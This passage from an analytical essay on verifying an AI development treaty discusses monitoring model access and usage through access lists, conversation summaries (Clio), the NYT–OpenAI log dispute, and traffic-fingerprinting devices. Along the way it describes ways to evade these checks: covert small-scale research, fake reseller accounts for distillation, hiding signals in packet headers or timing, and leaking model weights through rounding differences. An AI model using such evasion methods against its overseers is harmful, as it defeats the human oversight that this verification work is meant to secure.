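All this assumes that the reviewer gets to see the code. Much algorithmic research needs so little computing that it could take place where no inspector would look. In a 2025 study, Peter Barnett, one of the four who wrote the draft treaty, examined the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher, Barnett found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips supply, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight such chips running at half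 their theoretical speed perform that many operations in three days.

Neither of the draft's automatic checks would cover experiments of this size. A developer must keep chips in a monitored facility only if it has the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together, and must report a training run only if it uses more than 10²² operations. The research would still be illegal, but nobody would have to show it to an inspector. Lowering the limits wouldn't solve this, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

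Scher replies that ideas have to be tested at scale. People in the industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large ones. He also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the benefit of several of the most important innovations depended on how much computing the training used. A covert team would therefore need a large cluster to learn which of its ideas were useful, and inspectors would be much more likely to notice work on that scale. The draft estimates that 16 unmonitored H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

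The reply is convincing about the last step of the research, but a team could still collect promising ideas on a few hidden chips for years and test them all once its government leaves the agreement. If ten of them worked and each reduced the necessary computing by 20%, together they could reduce it to about 11% of the original amount (0.8¹⁰). The gains might not multiply exactly like this, but the country would restart with a considerable lead. Reviewing large training runs would keep the ideas out of use while the agreement lasted, but it wouldn't show that anyone had them.

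Inspectors would have to depend on people to find the small experiments. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective means against covert projects. He puts the number of researchers who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to keep track of many of them. He also guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort in frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

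In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the proposed methods as a "kitchen sink approach". He also warned that once AI systems do most of the research, inspectors could no longer concentrate on a limited number of human experts, because anyone with a capable model and some hidden chips could do the research.

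For that reason, the catalogue also includes preventing the development of models that can do such research. Scher suggests, for example, that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and that the model score below a set limit on tests of AI research. Both rules would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove what a model was trained on or that it lacks a skill.

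## Who uses a model and for what: checking access lists and usage records

An agreement might let a developer build a model with dangerous skills as long as only certain people can use it. AI companies already release some models this way. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a limited testing release of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company says is powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

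An inspector checking such a restriction would have four claims to verify, and each needs its own records.

| Claim | Records to check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These models are in use, including inside the company | Hashes of the weights on every machine that runs models | A model on a machine missing from the inventory |
| Only these people may use them | Access lists, contracts, identity checks | Somebody else behind an approved account |
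| They use them only for these purposes | Conversations, or summaries of them | Rare uses, and requests that look innocent |
| The records are complete | A count of traffic that the developer doesn't control | Traffic that leaves by another route |

A customer list leaves out the developer's own staff and AI agents. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an inspector couldn't have found it from a customer list. It is better to start with the machines, using ordinary software to hash the weights on each one and compare the results with the declared models. If the developer declares 12 models and the machines hold 13, the developer must explain the extra one. The agreement also has to define deployment, since the July attack happened during what was formally a test.

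### How outsiders reached Mythos

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documentation and a person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

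The group seems to have used a simple method. According to Fortune (2026), one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed its web address. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. It didn't say in that statement whether its own monitoring had noticed the group. Bloomberg's source said the group didn't use Mythos for hacking, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied in its published statements.

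If this account is right, Anthropic's list of approved organisations could have been accurate. The vendor was entitled to its environment, and the logs might have shown only that vendor's activity. An inspector who compared the list with the logs would have found that they matched.

The risk grows with the number of people behind each approved name. Suppose 50 organisations each give 200 people access, and each person independently has a one in 10,000 chance of sharing it with an outsider in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

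1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Software can reduce this risk by tying each account to a particular device and flagging logins from unexpected places. An inspector could also pick sessions at random and ask the organisation which employee ran each one and why. People would have to do this check, because it may involve phoning the employee.

An agreement could require a government to approve every user. The inspector could then compare the government's list with the developer's, which would expose a customer that the developer had added without permission. But approving an organisation doesn't reveal which people there use the model, so the two lists could have matched and still missed the group that gained access to Mythos.

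### Twenty-four thousand false customers

The name on an account can also be false from the start. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one.

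| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic says the companies used services that resell access to AI models. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. A single account might therefore carry requests from both an AI company and unrelated customers, and the account name would identify neither. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

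Individual requests revealed little. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, which any business might send once. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts exposed the campaigns. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so an inspector who examined them one at a time could easily have passed them all.

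To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. This is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on what customers entered when they registered. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. A court or a rival government would want to see the data behind both claims.

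### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

Even a correct list of users doesn't show what they do with the model. To find out, companies have had AI models summarise users' conversations, because there are too many for people to read and most are private.

Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
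2. Ordinary software groups conversations whose summaries are similar.
3. An AI model writes a title and description for each group, and the system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
4. An AI model arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to test Clio's accuracy. Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good enough to estimate how much of Claude's use is programming, but much less useful for finding out whether anybody uses Claude for a forbidden purpose.

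Suppose a million conversations include 50 about a restricted hacking technique. If Clio mistakenly groups one in a thousand of the others with them, the group will contain about 1,000 innocent conversations along with the 50. If the 50 form their own group but all come from three accounts, Clio's minimum group size will remove it. Anthropic chose that rule to protect privacy, but it also hides lone offenders.

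Clio is better at detecting misuse that spans many conversations. Anthropic reported using it to find a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the company's rules. The same approach suits detecting distillation, where the evidence is a pattern of repeated requests.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used AI models to sort more than a million messages into fixed categories, such as writing or programming. The researchers never saw the messages. To check the labels, they had people and models classify the same messages from a public collection. The models agreed well with people on whether a message concerned work, but less well on its topic.

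With a million messages, sampling error is at most about 0.1 percentage points for any category, so mistakes in labelling matter far more. For an inspector, the choice of messages would be a bigger problem than either. The study covered only consumer accounts and left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of having their messages train OpenAI's models, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions make sense in a study of everyday use, but they remove many of the people an inspector would be looking for.

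Google has gone furthest in keeping the data away from its own staff. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system for collecting data from people's phones. Its first application is to measure how often the classifiers are right in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device protection against unwanted content. Each phone encrypts its figures and sends them in a single message. Google's servers add up the figures without decrypting them. Small committees of phones then help decrypt the total, to which the protocol adds random noise so that nobody can work out one person's contribution. The process runs in a secure enclave, which proves to the phones that Google is using the published code.

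The data is encrypted partly because Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding weaknesses in enclaves. If an enclave fails, an attacker still can't read any individual's data in the server's memory. Gascón and Raykova give no figures for the accuracy of the totals, but the noise predictably distorts small totals proportionally more than large ones. If it typically shifts a total by about 10, a total of 40,000 remains almost exact, while a total of 3 could just as well be 0.

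An inspector could use the same design to count forbidden uses without seeing anyone's conversations, but the proof shows only that the enclave added up the labels correctly. If the developer's classifier labels a hacking request as homework, the enclave will count it as homework.

To enforce a ban on a specific use, the inspector would do better to have an AI model check every conversation for violations than to rely on the summary. People would then read the flagged conversations and sort out the false alarms, as in code review. Some of what they read would be private, a problem the New York Times case illustrates.

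### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The news publishers who searched OpenAI's training data also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users, so in May 2024 they asked for the conversations related to their work. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it couldn't look these up because it compresses old conversations for storage, after which only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations.

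The parties agreed to use a sample and then argued about its size. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers eventually accepted. OpenAI drew up a list of metadata, but the publishers picked the conversations from it, so OpenAI couldn't choose convenient ones.

The sample had to be large because relevant conversations are rare. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in 20 million. A sample of 100,000 would contain one to six of them.

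OpenAI used the same estimate to argue against handing over the sample. It said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that people ask ChatGPT about their immigration status, money and relationships. It proposed to search the sample for agreed terms and hand over only the matches. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs, after removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, finding that she had weighed privacy sufficiently. The News Plaintiffs quote him as noting that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose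 the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* confirms that he also rejected the proposal to hand over search results instead.

An inspector would want the same ruling, because with the whole sample the inspector can try new search terms or have an AI model look for paraphrases, instead of relying on a search run by the suspected developer. But the privacy objection is serious, and it would be stronger in an agreement between governments, because a foreign state would receive the conversations. Having an AI model read them inside an enclave would partly address this objection.

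OpenAI produced a sample that differed from the one the publishers had picked. In May 2025, Wang (2025) had ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, to keep all logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. The publishers allege that OpenAI went on deleting logs, that about 5% of the chosen conversations had disappeared before it produced the sample, and that it substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations after what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, though their figures for the two groups add up to slightly less.

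OpenAI also redacted the sample with an AI tool, which made more than 19 billion deletions, an average of over 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million conversations that Wang mentioned. She called the result unusable. OpenAI delivered a more readable version in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that it still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. An automated privacy filter can destroy evidence by accident, so an inspector should test it on invented conversations before using it on real ones.

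OpenAI disputes much of this. It told the court in August that it had not violated the preservation order, according to Moreno. Its spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). By then, Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

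Whoever is right, a gap of 10% is serious when the relevant conversations are so rare. The gap is more than 1,600 times as large as the highest estimate of their share, so in principle it could contain all of them. If conversations went missing at random, the publishers would have lost only about a tenth of the relevant ones and could allow for that, but conversations seldom disappear at random. Someone using a model for a forbidden purpose has more reason than most to delete the record, or to use a temporary chat that the company doesn't keep.

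### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

The publishers learned about the missing conversations because they already had a list of what should be there. An inspector needs such a list from a source that the developer can't edit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating one where a data centre connects to the outside world. Every customer conversation and every request from an employee who works elsewhere must pass through that connection.

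Their device would sit just inside the data centre, where incoming traffic has usually been decrypted. It would work as follows:

1. The device intercepts every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data.
2. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely, because the developer could hide messages there.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.
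4. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector, who records when each one arrived.
5. The developer stores the full contents.
6. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes. The developer must send the matching contents to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. An answer of 120 tokens leaves the data centre, followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. When the inspector picks the first hash, the developer has to produce both questions and both answers, in the right order.

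The inspector can test whether the developer's records are complete because it holds a hash of each conversation. If the developer deletes a conversation, a check of its hash will fail. The inspector needs to check only a sample. If the developer can't properly account for 0.1% of the hashes, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of revealing it, however large the data centre is.

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. The overwriting in step 2 needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Glass splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of the traffic, so the developer can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. If a hash covered a single token, the inspector could identify the token by hashing all 200,000 or so possible tokens and finding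 the match. Hashing a hundred packets together prevents this.

Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assume very wasteful formatting. Under these assumptions, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

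A harder problem is that a developer could smuggle information out in the answers themselves. The facility has to tolerate small rounding differences, as an inspector does when replaying answers on a trusted copy, and a developer could use those differences to encode information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They regard this as the worst case, and the leak would shrink if developers made their computations exactly repeatable.

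Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues point out that similar equipment already handles traffic at the necessary speed in stock exchanges and military networks, and they expect a small demonstration to cost little beyond the engineers' time. The scheme also relies on guards and physical inspection to rule out a second cable or a hidden radio, and it doesn't address data centres that the inspector doesn't know about. The device is meant to stop results from leaving the building, so the developer could still run forbidden work inside.

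### Complete records of unknown content

A hash of a request for help with a cyberattack looks like any other hash. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to a later stage to check whether the traffic complied with the rules. The hashes don't identify users either. The stored contents might include an account number, but the account could belong to a reseller or a careless contractor.

An AI model in the secure facility could read whatever the inspector picks and judge whether it breaks a rule. This would work well for common violations, because the inspector would know that the sample came from a complete record. But as with training data, a random sample would probably miss rare violations.

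To find those, the facility would have to read everything. The data centre in the storage example produces up to 6.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens a year. Reading them at $0.10 per million, the price used earlier for a small model, would cost about $630 million. It would be cheaper for the developer's own monitor to screen every conversation as it happens and store each verdict under the same hashes. The inspector could then recompute a random sample of the verdicts to check that the agreed monitor had run, and send people to review the conversations the monitor flagged.
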